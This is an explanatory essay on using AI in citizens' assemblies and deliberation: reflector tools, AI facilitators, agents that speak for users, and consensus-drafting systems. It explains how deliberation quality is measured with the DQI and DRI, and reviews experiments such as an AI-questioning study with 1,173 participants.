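# Does AI-mediated deliberation strengthen or replace citizens' own reasoning?

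## What deliberation is and where AI enters it

Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, listen to other people's reasons and stay open to changing their minds before they reach a shared judgement. Deliberative democracy, a branch of political theory, holds that the legitimacy of public decisions depends on such discussion among free and equal citizens, and that counting votes is not enough. A whole country cannot deliberate together, so practitioners have built smaller forums that try to do so on its behalf. The best known is the citizens' assembly (or mini-public), a randomly selected, broadly representative group of residents who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers and researchers now bring large language models (LLMs) into such forums. These AI systems are trained on text and can hold a conversation, summarise and write.

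### How a citizens' assembly works

France planned three national assemblies for the autumn of 2026, and one of them, "Un commun accord" in Paris, follows the usual sequence. Over July and August the organisers called about 200,000 randomly drawn telephone numbers to find 150 people who together resemble the French population in gender, age, education, occupation, region and urban or rural residence. They are scheduled to meet on six weekends between September 2026 and February 2027. The first two weekends are mainly for information and expert hearings. The members then deliberate and finally decide which proposals to put to the public, according to Mehr Demokratie's *France draws lots again*.

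More often the lottery has two stages. Organisers first invite randomly chosen people, often 10,000 to 30,000 of them, according to *before the assembly*, a chapter of the non-profit DemocracyNext's guide for organisers. They then select, from those who say yes, a group that matches the census. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who compared assemblies around the world for the OECD in 2020, found the two-stage lottery in 59 per cent of them. Organisers go to this effort because an open call tends to attract people who are older, richer, better educated and more urban than the population, and disproportionately men.

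In the learning stage, members read briefing material and question speakers. Experts attended in person in 79 per cent of the processes that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė studied, but members could request information and invite speakers in only 35 per cent. Whoever chooses the evidence has a good deal of influence over the discussion, and this was true long before anyone proposed giving that job to an AI.

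Facilitators then lead the members through discussion in small groups and plenary sessions, and make sure everyone gets to speak. The members draft recommendations in their own words, and the public authority considers each one and replies with its reasons, in the sequence the OECD sets out. The recommendations are nearly always advisory, but in three quarters of the 55 cases for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data, the authority implemented more than half of them.

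DemocracyNext's guide calls for deliberation to include at least four full days of meetings. The average in the OECD data was 3.7 days, spread over six or seven weeks.

### Cost, scale and the three-way trade-off

It also takes money, much of it to pay members and hire skilled facilitators. Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000 for Britain. National assemblies can cost far more. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), the French climate convention of 2019–20 had a budget of €5.4 million for 150 members, or €36,000 per member. Britain's climate assembly, which had 108 members and lasted less than half as long, cost £520,000.

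Few people get a seat for that money. In the July 2026 paper *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, DemocracyNext counts more than 1,000 such processes worldwide. Even with 200 seats each, the top of the usual range, they would have seated about 200,000 people in total.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describes the problem as a trilemma, following the political scientist James Fishkin. The three goals are political equality (every voice counts the same), participation by as many people as possible, and deliberation (citizens think the issue through). Pursuing any two tends to undermine the third. A general election has equality and mass participation, but nobody has to deliberate. Online forums let large numbers of people argue, but organised interests or unequal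 access can tilt the argument. In Fishkin's deliberative poll, a representative sample receives information, holds structured discussions and answers the same questions before and after. This achieves equality and deliberation, but only for a few hundred people.

Tessler and colleagues think AI might ease the trade-off because it removes a limit on human mediators, who can reconcile five written opinions but not a thousand. In the process they sketch for 1,000 residents, an AI would look for common ground within each of 100 virtual tables of ten people, then among the ten tables in each cluster, then among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

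Under the scheme, a resident does not exchange reasons with the other 990. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who favours using AI to scale assemblies up, accepts this loss. In a line quoted in Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, she says one must "let go the ideal of all minds engaged in one common deliberation". The scheme is also untried. The experiments behind it used groups of at most five, and Tessler and colleagues themselves warn that a system built to win endorsement from very large groups may produce short, bland statements.

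### Five jobs for AI

Much of the AI now in assemblies does clerical work such as transcription. Five other jobs come closer to deliberation itself.

The first is **questioning a participant**. An AI reflector is an LLM that asks one person about their own view before the group meets and supplies no answers. DemocracyNext's July paper describes a similar use of Cartographer, an app by Plural Reality, in Japanese assemblies. After an expert speaks and takes questions, each member works alone with the app to sort out what they think and what they do not yet understand. The members at each table then look at the results together on a large screen and start to talk.

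**Supplying information** is the second. Tessler and colleagues describe an "expert on tap", an LLM that members could consult for facts. It would answer from vetted, balanced material or a web search.

An AI can also **speak for a participant**. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where each user's AI agent interviews them and keeps a written memory of their views. The agent periodically looks through the open debates, joins those it judges it knows enough about, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the proposed conclusions. A weekly email invites the user to check one of these actions. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents and 140 deliberations, and users did not need to know about most of the debates their agents had joined.

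**Moderating** can be quite mechanical. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform allocates speaking turns automatically and keeps the group to a timed agenda, so that confident talkers do not take over. An AI facilitator is an LLM that takes a more active part in the live discussion by summarising, asking questions, raising objections or inviting quiet members to speak.

The last job is **writing the joint text**, or group statement, which is meant to express what a group can jointly endorse. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine collects a written opinion from each participant, drafts many candidate statements, predicts how each person would rank them and returns the winning statement for comment.

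### What "strengthen" and "replace" mean

Deliberation involves working out what each member thinks, weighing the evidence, answering objections and finding a compromise. Almost any of these tools can strengthen or replace citizens' reasoning, depending on who does each step. AI strengthens their reasoning when they still do these steps themselves and do them better, or do steps they would otherwise have skipped. It replaces their reasoning when the system does the steps and citizens receive the result.

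| The AI's job | Citizens do the reasoning when | The AI does it when |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning a participant | the member has to find the answer | the AI infers a position from the member's profile and hands it over |
| Supplying information | the member asks, compares and judges | the AI weighs the competing claims and reports a verdict |
| Speaking for a participant | the member settles the argument before the agent makes it | the agent argues and ranks while the member is away |
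| Moderating | members answer one another | members mostly react to the AI's framing |
| Writing the joint text | members argue over the draft and rewrite it | members approve compromises they did not work out |

Many real cases fall between supporting citizens' reasoning and replacing it. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly worked in seven languages. At the end of the day, a tool named Dembrane gave each member a summary in their own language, which a facilitator had checked. The AI did some summarising that members could have done, but it gave the assembly a common text to argue about. DemocracyNext treats this as a real loss that may be worth accepting, whereas translation and captioning take almost nothing away from members, and handing over the whole task of making sense of the discussion defeats the purpose of holding it.

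An AI that replaces members' reasoning might still write a better recommendation than they could have, and they might fully understand why it is better. DemocracyNext offers no general rule for whether a better recommendation justifies that replacement. Its priority is whether members become more capable through the process and keep that ability once the tool is gone.

### The two leading positions

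Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI can lower the barriers to deliberating online at a small cost for each extra participant. In their account, complex policy overwhelms people's attention, people mistrust opponents, platforms amplify the most active accounts, and advertising rewards outrage. AI can prompt people to reflect when they first meet a contentious topic, cluster and summarise thousands of comments, and keep discussion civil and participation even. None of this requires AI to reach a conclusion for anyone. The three authors want AI to make information easier to access without rushing the slow process in which people take in other views and revise their own.

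This programme is more limited than the title suggests. Enríquez and colleagues separate AI that finds agreement among positions people have already written from AI that generates the agreement, and they think the second risks substituting for deliberation. They also do not want AI to speak on citizens' behalf, so they firmly support perhaps three of the five jobs. They grant that the evidence shows only that components can work in carefully designed settings. They reply to sceptics that the real choice is between AI designed for good deliberation and AI designed to hold attention. That is a fair answer where the alternative is social media, but it is weaker for a city council planning an assembly, which can hire a human facilitator.

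Palomo Hernández's 2025 study of the Habermas Machine gives the critics' case most fully. He objects that the system makes agreement the purpose of deliberation, and that people take part alone and in private. They write twice, rank twice and never answer one another. In his view, deliberation is for working out what one's preferences ought to be, but the machine takes preferences as given and searches for the text that best satisfies them. He argues that this leaves citizens the secondary role of supplying input. By contrast, Tessler and colleagues describe the AI's drafts as proposals that participants can critique, refine or reject.

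Palomo Hernández's argument is also limited, because he examines one experimental system and notes that many of his criticisms apply to assemblies run by humans. An AI that questions members before they meet, or allocates speaking time while they talk, does not isolate anyone.

Both sides want citizens to do the reasoning, and both distrust machine-made consensus. They are likely to disagree about summaries. Enríquez and colleagues treat clustering and summarising as removing a barrier, but DemocracyNext reports that one facilitator at a practitioners' meeting in May 2026 said that clustering ideas into themes "is the heart of the process". If the facilitator is right, sorting comments is already deliberation, and an AI that does the sorting has taken over part of the citizens' work.

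### How to read the experiments

Experiments can test some of this. A good experiment uses random assignment, meaning that chance decides who gets the AI, so the people with and without it are otherwise alike on average. Those without it are the control group, and what they get instead matters because comparing the AI with no help answers a different question from comparing it with a trained human facilitator. In preregistration, researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they collect the data, so that readers can see whether they have picked out the one measure in twenty that came out well.

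Effect size is how large a difference is. The usual measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores; 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. If people rate their understanding from 1 to 7 with a typical spread of 1.5 points, a d of 0.2 is a gain of 0.3 points. Someone drawn at random from the AI group would then outscore someone drawn at random from the control group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. In a study with thousands of participants, even a difference this small can be statistically significant.

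*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) points out that high ratings for the Habermas Machine's group statements could mean either that participants reasoned their way to common ground or that the AI found a wording nobody minded. Most of the published experiments used language models weaker than those of December 2026, so they may understate both how much AI can now help and how much reasoning it can take over.

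## The standards deliberation is judged by, and how they are measured

Whether AI strengthens or replaces citizens' reasoning depends on what counts as reasoning together. Most definitions draw on the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, as does the best-known method of scoring a discussion.

### Habermas's rules

In Habermas's discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, including the bad ones. People have to find out whether a norm meets this standard by giving and criticising reasons, and the better argument should win, whoever makes it. Habermas calls this communicative action. Its opposite is strategic action, in which a speaker mainly wants to get their way.

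*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) condenses the theory into six rules. Anyone competent may take part. Speakers should justify their claims, consider the common good, and treat other groups, demands and objections with respect. They should also be sincere and look for a solution that everyone could accept, even if they don't find one.

Equality of voice belongs to the first rule. *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation* (Hammond, 2025) quotes Habermas's account of it as a set of permissions. Anyone able to speak and act may join in, make any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. "Everyone is allowed to question any assertion whatever", and no coercion may stop them. The permission to question assertions matters for AI because a system's summary of a discussion is an assertion about what the group said, so members should be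 able to challenge it as freely as they would a neighbour's.

Later theorists loosened the rules. Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders objected that requiring calm, logical argument favours people who already speak that way, and they wanted room for storytelling and rhetoric. Chantal Mouffe thinks that conflict is permanent in politics and that talk of rational consensus hides who holds power. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer responded to the criticism of consensus with the idea of meta-consensus, in which people agree on which values, beliefs and options deserve consideration, even if they choose differently. On this view, a group can deliberate well and still end up divided. Two neighbours may both accept that clean air and shop income matter to a decision about traffic, for example, and vote on opposite sides. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) sketches the history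 of meta-consensus.

### Deference and staged discussion

Habermas's rules apply to the people in the conversation, while the philosopher Cristina Lafont is more concerned with everyone outside it. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) she objects to arrangements that expect citizens to defer blindly, meaning to obey decisions without being able to check whether they could accept the reasons behind them. These arrangements include rule by experts and citizens' assemblies whose recommendations would bind the public. An assembly's members resemble the population at first, but learning and discussion change their minds, and the people outside have not gone through the same process. Lafont would rather have assemblies put their reasons into public debate, where other citizens can take them up or reject them.

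AI also makes blind deference possible inside the assembly. A member who approves a summary of a debate they could not follow, or a compromise whose trade-offs they never saw, defers to the system much as the public would defer to the assembly. Members who can read the comments behind a summary and send it back for correction are not relying on the tool blindly, because they keep control over the reasons.

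Hammond objects that scholars have turned Habermas's rules into a checklist. Habermas called his list of conditions the ideal speech situation, and in her reading he never meant anyone to build it. People who argue in earnest have to presuppose that the conditions are roughly fair, because otherwise arguing would be pointless. Reality always falls short of what they presuppose, which gives them grounds to criticise it. Habermas himself called it "puzzling" that his standard had been turned into a list of criteria, and Hammond cites the index that Steenbergen and colleagues built as an example.

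Hammond compares two societies. In one, citizens expect open argument about how they are governed and practise it, imperfectly, in everyday life. In the other, they deliberate almost perfectly, but only during organised events. She thinks the first is closer to deliberative democracy. She adds that organised events can do harm when sponsors set the agenda and organisers instil the norms, because steering people is a poor way to make them independent. An AI that prompts every speaker for a justification would steer people in the same way.

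This is a good objection to treating a high score in one deliberation as proof that democracy is healthier. It is less useful to a city official deciding whether to use AI in that deliberation, since a political culture is much harder to observe than a transcript. Hammond also allows that assemblies might spread deliberative habits over time, which researchers can check if they study people after the event as well as during it.

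### Thinking alone and arguing with others

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2000 that much of deliberation is "deliberation within", the inner work of taking in information, weighing considerations and imagining how things look to somebody else. Millions of citizens cannot all talk to one another, but each can think with the others in mind. Goodin and Niemeyer found some support for this in 2003. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attitudes of jurors in the 2003 study shifted more while they gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussion.

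The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber trust solitary thinking much less. Under their argumentative theory of reasoning (2011), people evolved the ability to reason in order to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. Someone thinking alone therefore tends to collect reasons for what they already believe, and nobody points out the weak ones. This bias does less harm in a group that disagrees, because each side tests the other's case. Hélène Landemore, who advocates using AI to scale up assemblies, has worked with Mercier on what this means for democracy. If they are right, discussion should improve judgement when people disagree, while thinking alone or talking only with like-minded people should harden opinions.

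If Goodin is right, an AI that only asks citizens questions can do good, and people should arrive at the meeting with better-considered views. If Mercier and Sperber are right, the same questions may only help people rehearse the views they already hold, and a useful AI would need to raise objections. An AI that agreed with everything could be worse than none, because users might think their view had withstood criticism.

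Mercier and Sperber's theory also implies that people are fairly good at finding faults in an opponent's argument, so they should be able to resist a bad argument from an AI. They may be less alert if they see the AI as a neutral judge, a risk of AI mediation that *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, raises.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because people can think alone in quite different ways. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Philip Fernbach and others, who asked people to explain step by step how a policy would produce its effects. Their views became less extreme and they became humbler about what they knew, which did not happen when people listed reasons for their position. An AI that asks questions could therefore have this effect or not, depending on what it asks.

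The evidence from the juries is also weaker than it seems, because a change of attitude is not necessarily a sign of good reasoning. Niemeyer has since made this point himself, noting with Veri and colleagues in *How Deliberation Happens* (2024) that opinions also change when a group polarises.

### Scoring what people say

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) turns Habermas's rules into a coding scheme. Steenbergen and colleagues illustrated it with a parliamentary debate. A coder takes one speech at a time, keeps only the parts that contain a demand, or a proposal about what should or should not be done, and scores those parts on seven dimensions. The index leaves out sincerity because nobody can observe whether a speaker's stated preferences are real.

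The debate took place in the British House of Commons on 27 February 1998 and concerned government policy for women. It contained 56 speeches that made a demand.

*Participation* is 0 if an interruption disturbs the speaker and 1 otherwise. All 56 speeches scored 1.

*Level of justification* is scored from 0 to 3. One MP scored 0 for requesting continued support for a fair-play programme without giving a reason. Another hinted that parents would spend their childcare allowance on washing machines if they did not need receipts, and scored 1 because she gave a reason but no argument to back it up. A third scored 2 for linking a policy to its effect, by supporting separate taxation of men and women because it would help abused women find the courage to leave home. An MP who gave three complete reasons for extending family-friendly employment to fathers scored 3.

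*Content of justification* is coded 0 if a speech appeals to a group's interest, 1 if it is neutral and 2 if it appeals to the common good, either as the greatest good for the greatest number or as help for the worst off. A speech that appeals to both a group's interest and the common good receives both codes.

Three dimensions cover respect. Coders score *respect toward groups*, meaning the people a policy would help, and *respect toward demands* as 0 for disrespect, 1 for implicit respect and 2 for explicit respect. They score *respect toward counterarguments* by whether the speaker ignores an objection (0), mentions it and disparages it (1), mentions it neutrally (2) or explicitly values it (3).

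A speech scores 0 for *constructive politics* if the speaker sticks to their position, 1 if they propose a compromise that belongs to another debate, and 2 if the compromise fits the current debate. Every speech in the Commons debate scored 0.

Suppose an online assembly is discussing whether to close the high street to cars, and someone has already argued for closing it because of the fumes. One member writes, "The high street should stay open to cars." Another replies, "The worry about deliveries is a fair one. I would still close it, because cars cause most of the fumes there, so everyone in town would breathe cleaner air. Vans could come in before ten."

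| Dimension | Possible codes | Bare assertion | Justified reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0–1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | 0 | 2 |
| Content of justification | 0–2 | 1 | 2 |
| Respect toward groups | 0–2 | 1 | 1 |
| Respect toward demands | 0–2 | 1 | 1 |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0–3 | 0 | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 0–15 | 4 | 12 |

The assertion scores 0 on counterarguments because its writer ignored the point about fumes, but it still gets 4 points because it is neutral and polite and was not interrupted. The reply earns 2 for justification because it gives one complete reason. A coder who read the delivery hours as a second justified demand would give it 3. In the Commons debate, the two coders agreed on 91.5 per cent of their 504 judgements overall, but on only 73 per cent of those about the level of justification.

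Researchers also choose whether to add up all seven codes. Steenbergen and colleagues expected that some or all of the dimensions would form a scale, depending on the debate. Li and colleagues added up the codes when they scored online groups, some of which had prepared with an AI. They replaced participation with engagement in the conversation and had an LLM do the coding.

A score of 12 does not show that a discussion was good deliberation. Bächtiger and Lindell note that researchers have no threshold separating high quality from low, so the index is more useful for comparing discussions than for passing or failing one. Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009), a group that includes the index's inventors, add in *Conclusion and research outlook* that agreement between coders does not show that the index is valid.

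The DQI also has a problem when AI is involved, because it rewards what language models do easily. When a colleague raised a concern about pensions in the Commons debate, the minister replied that this was "an important issue" and that a review was consulting actuaries. This courteous formula earned her the top code for valuing a counterargument. A clarifying question scores nothing because it contains no demand. If a speaker supports a demand only with a story from their own life, the coder would probably treat the story as an illustration and give the justification 1 out of 3, the sort of bias Young and Sanders complained about. A member who pastes in a polished message from an AI could outscore a neighbour who thought hard and wrote clumsily. The index omits the rule of sincerity, which might have told them apart.

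### Scoring whether reasons and choices fit

Researchers who use the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) survey participants before and after they deliberate, rather than analyzing the transcript. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a few policy options. In *Deliberative Reason Index*, Niemeyer and Veri check, for every pair of participants, whether the two agree on the options about as much as they agree on the considerations.

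They measure agreement by Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two people put the items in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Let r_c be a pair's correlation on considerations and r_p their correlation on policy options. On a graph with r_c on one axis and r_p on the other, a perfectly consistent pair lies on the diagonal. The distance of any other pair from the diagonal is

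d = |r_c − r_p| / √2

For each person i, Niemeyer and Veri average this distance over all the pairs that include i. They call the average D̄ᵢ and rescale it:

DRIᵢ = (−2D̄ᵢ + λ) / λ

Here λ is the theoretical maximum average distance, √2/2 or about 0.71 for a pair. The group's DRI is the average of its members' scores. A score of 1 means that agreement on reasons and agreement on choices match perfectly, and 0 means no consistency across the group as a whole. A score near −1 would mean that people draw opposite conclusions from the same opinions, which Niemeyer and Veri think is very unlikely.

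In this example, two people, Ana and Ben, take a shorter survey than a real one. Ana ranks five considerations about the high street in this order: clean air, child safety, access for disabled people, shop income, cost to the council. Ben swaps the first two and keeps the rest the same, so r_c is 0.9. Ana ranks the four options in this order: close the street, close it at weekends, charge cars, leave it alone. Ben's order is close it at weekends, leave it alone, close it, charge cars. The two orders are unrelated, so r_p is 0. The distance d is 0.9/√2, or 0.64. For two people the formula simplifies to 1 − 2 × |r_c − r_p|, which gives 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Ana and Ben say they care about nearly the same things but rank the policies in unrelated orders, so at least one of them has left something out.

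They then talk, and the conversation could go in several ways.

| | r_c (considerations) | r_p (options) | DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before they talk | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Ben realises that access matters most to him, then shop income, and keeps his choice | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Ben keeps his considerations and moves full closure up to second place, ahead of leaving the street alone and charging | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
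| Ben realises that access matters most to him, then shop income, but goes along with Ana's ranking | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

In the second row, they disagree about policy as much as before, but they can see why. In the last row, they agree completely on policy, but the score is negative.

The original formula stays within its scale only if r_c and r_p differ by 1 or less. If Ben had started with the options in the reverse of Ana's order, the pair would have scored −2.8. Umbelino and Veri's (2026) software package for these surveys, *deliberr*, uses an adjusted formula by default and keeps the original as an option, so anyone comparing scores needs to know which formula produced them.

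In practice most groups score above 0. One exception was a jury of 12 citizens in Far North Queensland, which started just below 0. It was considering what to do about the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through rainforest. Before deliberating, the jurors largely agreed that the rainforest and reef deserved protection, but they disagreed about the road. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this to misleading claims from both environmental and developmental interests. By the end, the jury's DRI had risen to 0.49, and the group had gone from favouring an upgrade to a strong majority for closing the road.

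The DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied. In the two studies with control groups, people who only filled in the surveys showed no significant change. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (Veri and Niemeyer, 2025) later covered 22 forums with 427 participants and found a large average gain, with a Hedges' g of 0.89 (a version of Cohen's d that corrects for small samples). Results were poorer in forums that voted, perhaps because people who expect a vote concentrate on winning it.

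The DRI depends heavily on the list of statements. The score before deliberation may be too high if the statements are so general that everyone can accept them, or too low if they leave out something pivotal. Writing them takes interviews and a lot of media analysis, so Flechtner developed a method, for a Swiss assembly on health costs, that uses an LLM to draft them from news articles. This saves work, but it also lets the LLM's output influence which considerations count.

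The DRI can also rise for reasons other than discussion. Niemeyer and colleagues grant that information alone can raise it somewhat, and that the effects of information and discussion are hard to separate. They say the score could also rise if members unconsciously adopted an expert's framework, but consider this unlikely where members hear diverse views. This is less reassuring when one AI briefs every member, because they could all absorb the same framing. A fair test of such an AI needs a comparison group that receives the same information without the AI.

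The two kinds of measure can give very different results for the same discussion. *The Deliberative Deficit* reviews 1,980 discussions in which five LLM agents debated topics from real citizens' assemblies, using 11 configurations of frontier models. The agents did about as well as people on procedural quality, but their gains in DRI were small and came mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. They also began with only about a third of the diversity of views in human assemblies. No citizens took part, so this is not evidence about people who use AI to deliberate. But it is a strong reason not to treat polite, well-justified talk as proof of reasoning, especially when an AI may have written some of it.

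### Why satisfaction, endorsement and agreement are not enough

Many studies of AI in deliberation report simpler outcomes, such as whether participants liked the process, endorsed the group statement or moved closer together in their views. These results are useful, but they do not measure reasoning.

Satisfaction depends on how the process felt. Participants may dislike a very useful discussion because someone showed the flaws in their favourite argument, or enjoy one that avoided the subject. Asking people how well they now understand the issue is only a little better, because people overestimate their understanding of policies and often discover this only when they have to explain how one would work.

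As already mentioned, a text can gain endorsement through wording that nobody minds. This is part of the objection in Communications of the ACM to the Habermas Machine study, which measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to respect or understand one another. Endorsement is better evidence of whether people accept the outcome, which matters for a different reason.

Agreement can come from conformity or fatigue, as it might have for Ben in the last row of the table. As Niemeyer and Veri put it, "consensus does not connote reason". A tool built to maximise agreement could therefore succeed at that while its users reason no better than before, or worse.

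### Five questions for each use of AI

1. Do participants give reasons and answer one another's? The DQI covers part of this, but for AI it also matters who thought of the reasons.
2. Does their understanding grow, both of the issue and of why other people disagree? A knowledge test or a rise in DRI is better evidence than participants' own ratings.
3. Is every voice equal? Speaking time is the easiest thing to count. It is harder, and probably more important, to find out whose points reach the summary and the final text.
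4. Is the outcome the participants' own? Endorsement is relevant here, but by Lafont's standard members must also be able to see the reasons behind a text and change it.
5. Does the ability last? To find out, researchers have to test people after the event, without the AI.

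## AI that asks citizens questions before they meet

Designers who use an AI to question each member before the meeting hope to give people the benefits of Goodin's "deliberation within" without the bias towards their own side that Mercier and Sperber expect when people think alone. Questioning is probably the least intrusive of AI's five roles, since the AI can do it without supplying facts, writing for the group or joining the discussion.

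### The proposal

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) named the AI reflector in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They begin by criticizing opinion polls, in which the pollster chooses the question and the possible answers, and people who have never thought about the subject pick an answer anyway. Many opinions form only when someone asks for them, so how they ask matters a great deal.

Their reflector therefore begins with an open question. Each person privately writes whatever they like, and an LLM prompts them to think further, for instance by asking them to clarify or justify it. An LLM then merges everyone's answers into a summary of where the group agrees, where it remains divided and why. Only the questioning concerns the person's own reasoning. The merging is a form of writing the group's statement, which a later section covers.

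Revel and Pénigaud want people to do this reasoning themselves because they think only that can give the result authority. An LLM has nothing at stake and cannot answer for its judgements. The text it produces has democratic value only if people can recognise it as theirs or reject it. Revel and Pénigaud would use such texts to guide public debate, never as binding decisions.

Revel and Pénigaud concede that private reflection lacks people's attempts to persuade one another, but they also see an advantage in it. Assembly members who come to support the common good over several months may do so partly out of conformity, and confident speakers can sway a room. Someone thinking in private is safe from both, but may rely on the AI instead and give in to whatever objection it raises. Revel and Pénigaud suggest that human facilitators, who are trained to notice pressure and lopsided argument, should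 help researchers look for this.

Besides asking questions, their reflector may offer arguments, testimony and contradictory facts when the user requests them or when the conversation seems to need them.

An AI that only asks questions can still convey an argument. In a study that Li and colleagues cite, Danry and colleagues (2023) had an AI frame its explanations as questions. People judged the logic of claims more accurately with the questions than with the explanations. This favours asking, but each question was based on an explanation, so the system had already worked out the conclusion the person should reach. That is harmless in a logic exercise, which has a correct answer, but a question built the same way about whether to close a high street to cars would be an argument for one side, because that choice has no correct answer.

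### The rules for the tested reflector

In 2026, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT, including Revel, tested a stricter version that ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model much weaker than the strongest systems of that time. They instructed it to help people state their view and the main reason for it, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and understand how an opponent might reason. It could ask someone to explain step by step how a policy would work in practice. Its replies were two or three sentences long.

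The AI was not allowed to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the person's view, or suggest that changing it was better than keeping it. Nor could it make people less extreme, invent counterarguments just to challenge them, or apply emotional pressure. It had no web access, and if somebody asked for a fact, it told them to look it up. Of 53 people who received that advice, 22 reported searching.

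Two of the permissions still let the AI do some of the reasoning. It could introduce one competing consideration when that seemed more helpful than asking the person for one. In the last two minutes, it also moved towards a summary of the person's view, so that they would have something clear to take into the discussion. The AI therefore helped them summarise their position, which is part of working out what they think.

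### Seven minutes of preparation, ten minutes of talk

Li and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The final sample was 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. They rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7.

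The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to the AI, some wrote unaided answers to three questions taken from the AI's instructions, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Participants who had done the same activity then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in groups of three, without AI. Where possible, each group included at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy.

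An LLM scored every relevant message on the Discourse Quality Index, and each group's result was the average score of its messages. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d.

| Comparison | All groups | Groups that disagreed | Groups on one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI questions vs. video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| AI questions vs. writing alone | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Writing alone vs. video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

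About 62 per cent of the AI groups scored above the median video group, while writing alone made no detectable difference. The AI's advantage over the video was only 0.23 points on an index that runs to about 15, which counts as a small-to-moderate effect because the groups' averages lay close together. That is equivalent to about one message in four earning one more point, whereas the two messages about the high street in the previous section differed by eight points.

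The advantage over the video held up in every reanalysis Li and colleagues ran. The advantage over writing was less robust, and fell just short of statistical significance when they gave each member equal weight instead of each message. It is also unclear which habits improved. Li and colleagues point to better justifications, more effort to build consensus and more respect for counterarguments, and the estimates are in that direction. But only one of 21 comparisons on separate dimensions was statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce.

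Mercier and Sperber would expect preparation to help most where people disagree, and the table seems to support this. However, only 88 groups were one-sided, and the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as in the other groups. The comparison also partly reflects the topic, because more than half of the groups discussing public broadcasting were one-sided, whereas every Medicaid group had both sides.

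One-sided groups also became more extreme as they talked, whatever their preparation. The increase was smallest in groups the AI had questioned, but the difference was not statistically significant. Asking people to imagine an opponent does not seem to replace having one in the discussion.

One finding is more encouraging for equality of voice. Writing alone mainly raised the scores of people already near the top, but the AI's questions raised scores at every level. Perhaps writing without prompts helps most when people already know how to develop their ideas.

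Li and colleagues give matched examples chosen to illustrate the effect. In one pair, both participants strongly opposed live facial recognition because of privacy. The first, who wrote alone, noted that it might help find missing people, but told the group only stories of police abuse and scored 3.8. The AI made the case for public safety to the second and asked how a supporter would answer the privacy concerns. In the group, this participant acknowledged that the technology was "useful for capturing criminals and missing people" before explaining why they still opposed it, and scored 7.4. Neither changed their opinion.

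The AI had supplied the public-safety argument, and the participant earned credit on the index for acknowledging it. The person who wrote alone had thought of much the same argument but did not use it. In this pair, at least, the AI helped less by finding the other side's reasons than by getting someone to take them seriously in front of others.

### Why writing alone made people less sure and more extreme

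People who wrote alone rated their understanding of how the policy would work lower than the video group did (d = −0.20), and they took slightly more extreme positions (d = 0.14). This combination is odd, because you might expect people who have just discovered how little they know to become more cautious.

The usual explanation for the drop in understanding is the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002. People think they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. Someone may be sure that charging cars to enter the high street would clear the traffic, but unable to say where the drivers would go instead. Fernbach and colleagues found in 2013 that explaining a policy step by step can weaken the illusion and moderate people's views, whereas listing reasons does not.

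Li and colleagues found that participants admitted not knowing something in 41.7 per cent of the written reflections and 21.5 per cent of the conversations with the AI. The written instructions asked everyone what they did not know, whereas the AI asked only when it seemed useful. The fall in self-rated understanding came entirely from people who made such an admission. They rated their understanding at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 4.9 in the video group and about 5 among everyone else.

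The more extreme views still need explaining. The written instructions also included a question about the main consideration behind the person's view, which is close to asking for a list of reasons, but no question about how the policy would work step by step. So one question may have exposed the illusion while another hardened the opinion. Li and colleagues call the mechanism an open question.

The rise in extremity may need less explanation than it seems to. It was 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 3, only just reached statistical significance as one of 18 comparisons in that survey, and had disappeared by the end of the discussion. The drop in self-rated understanding was clearer and lasted.

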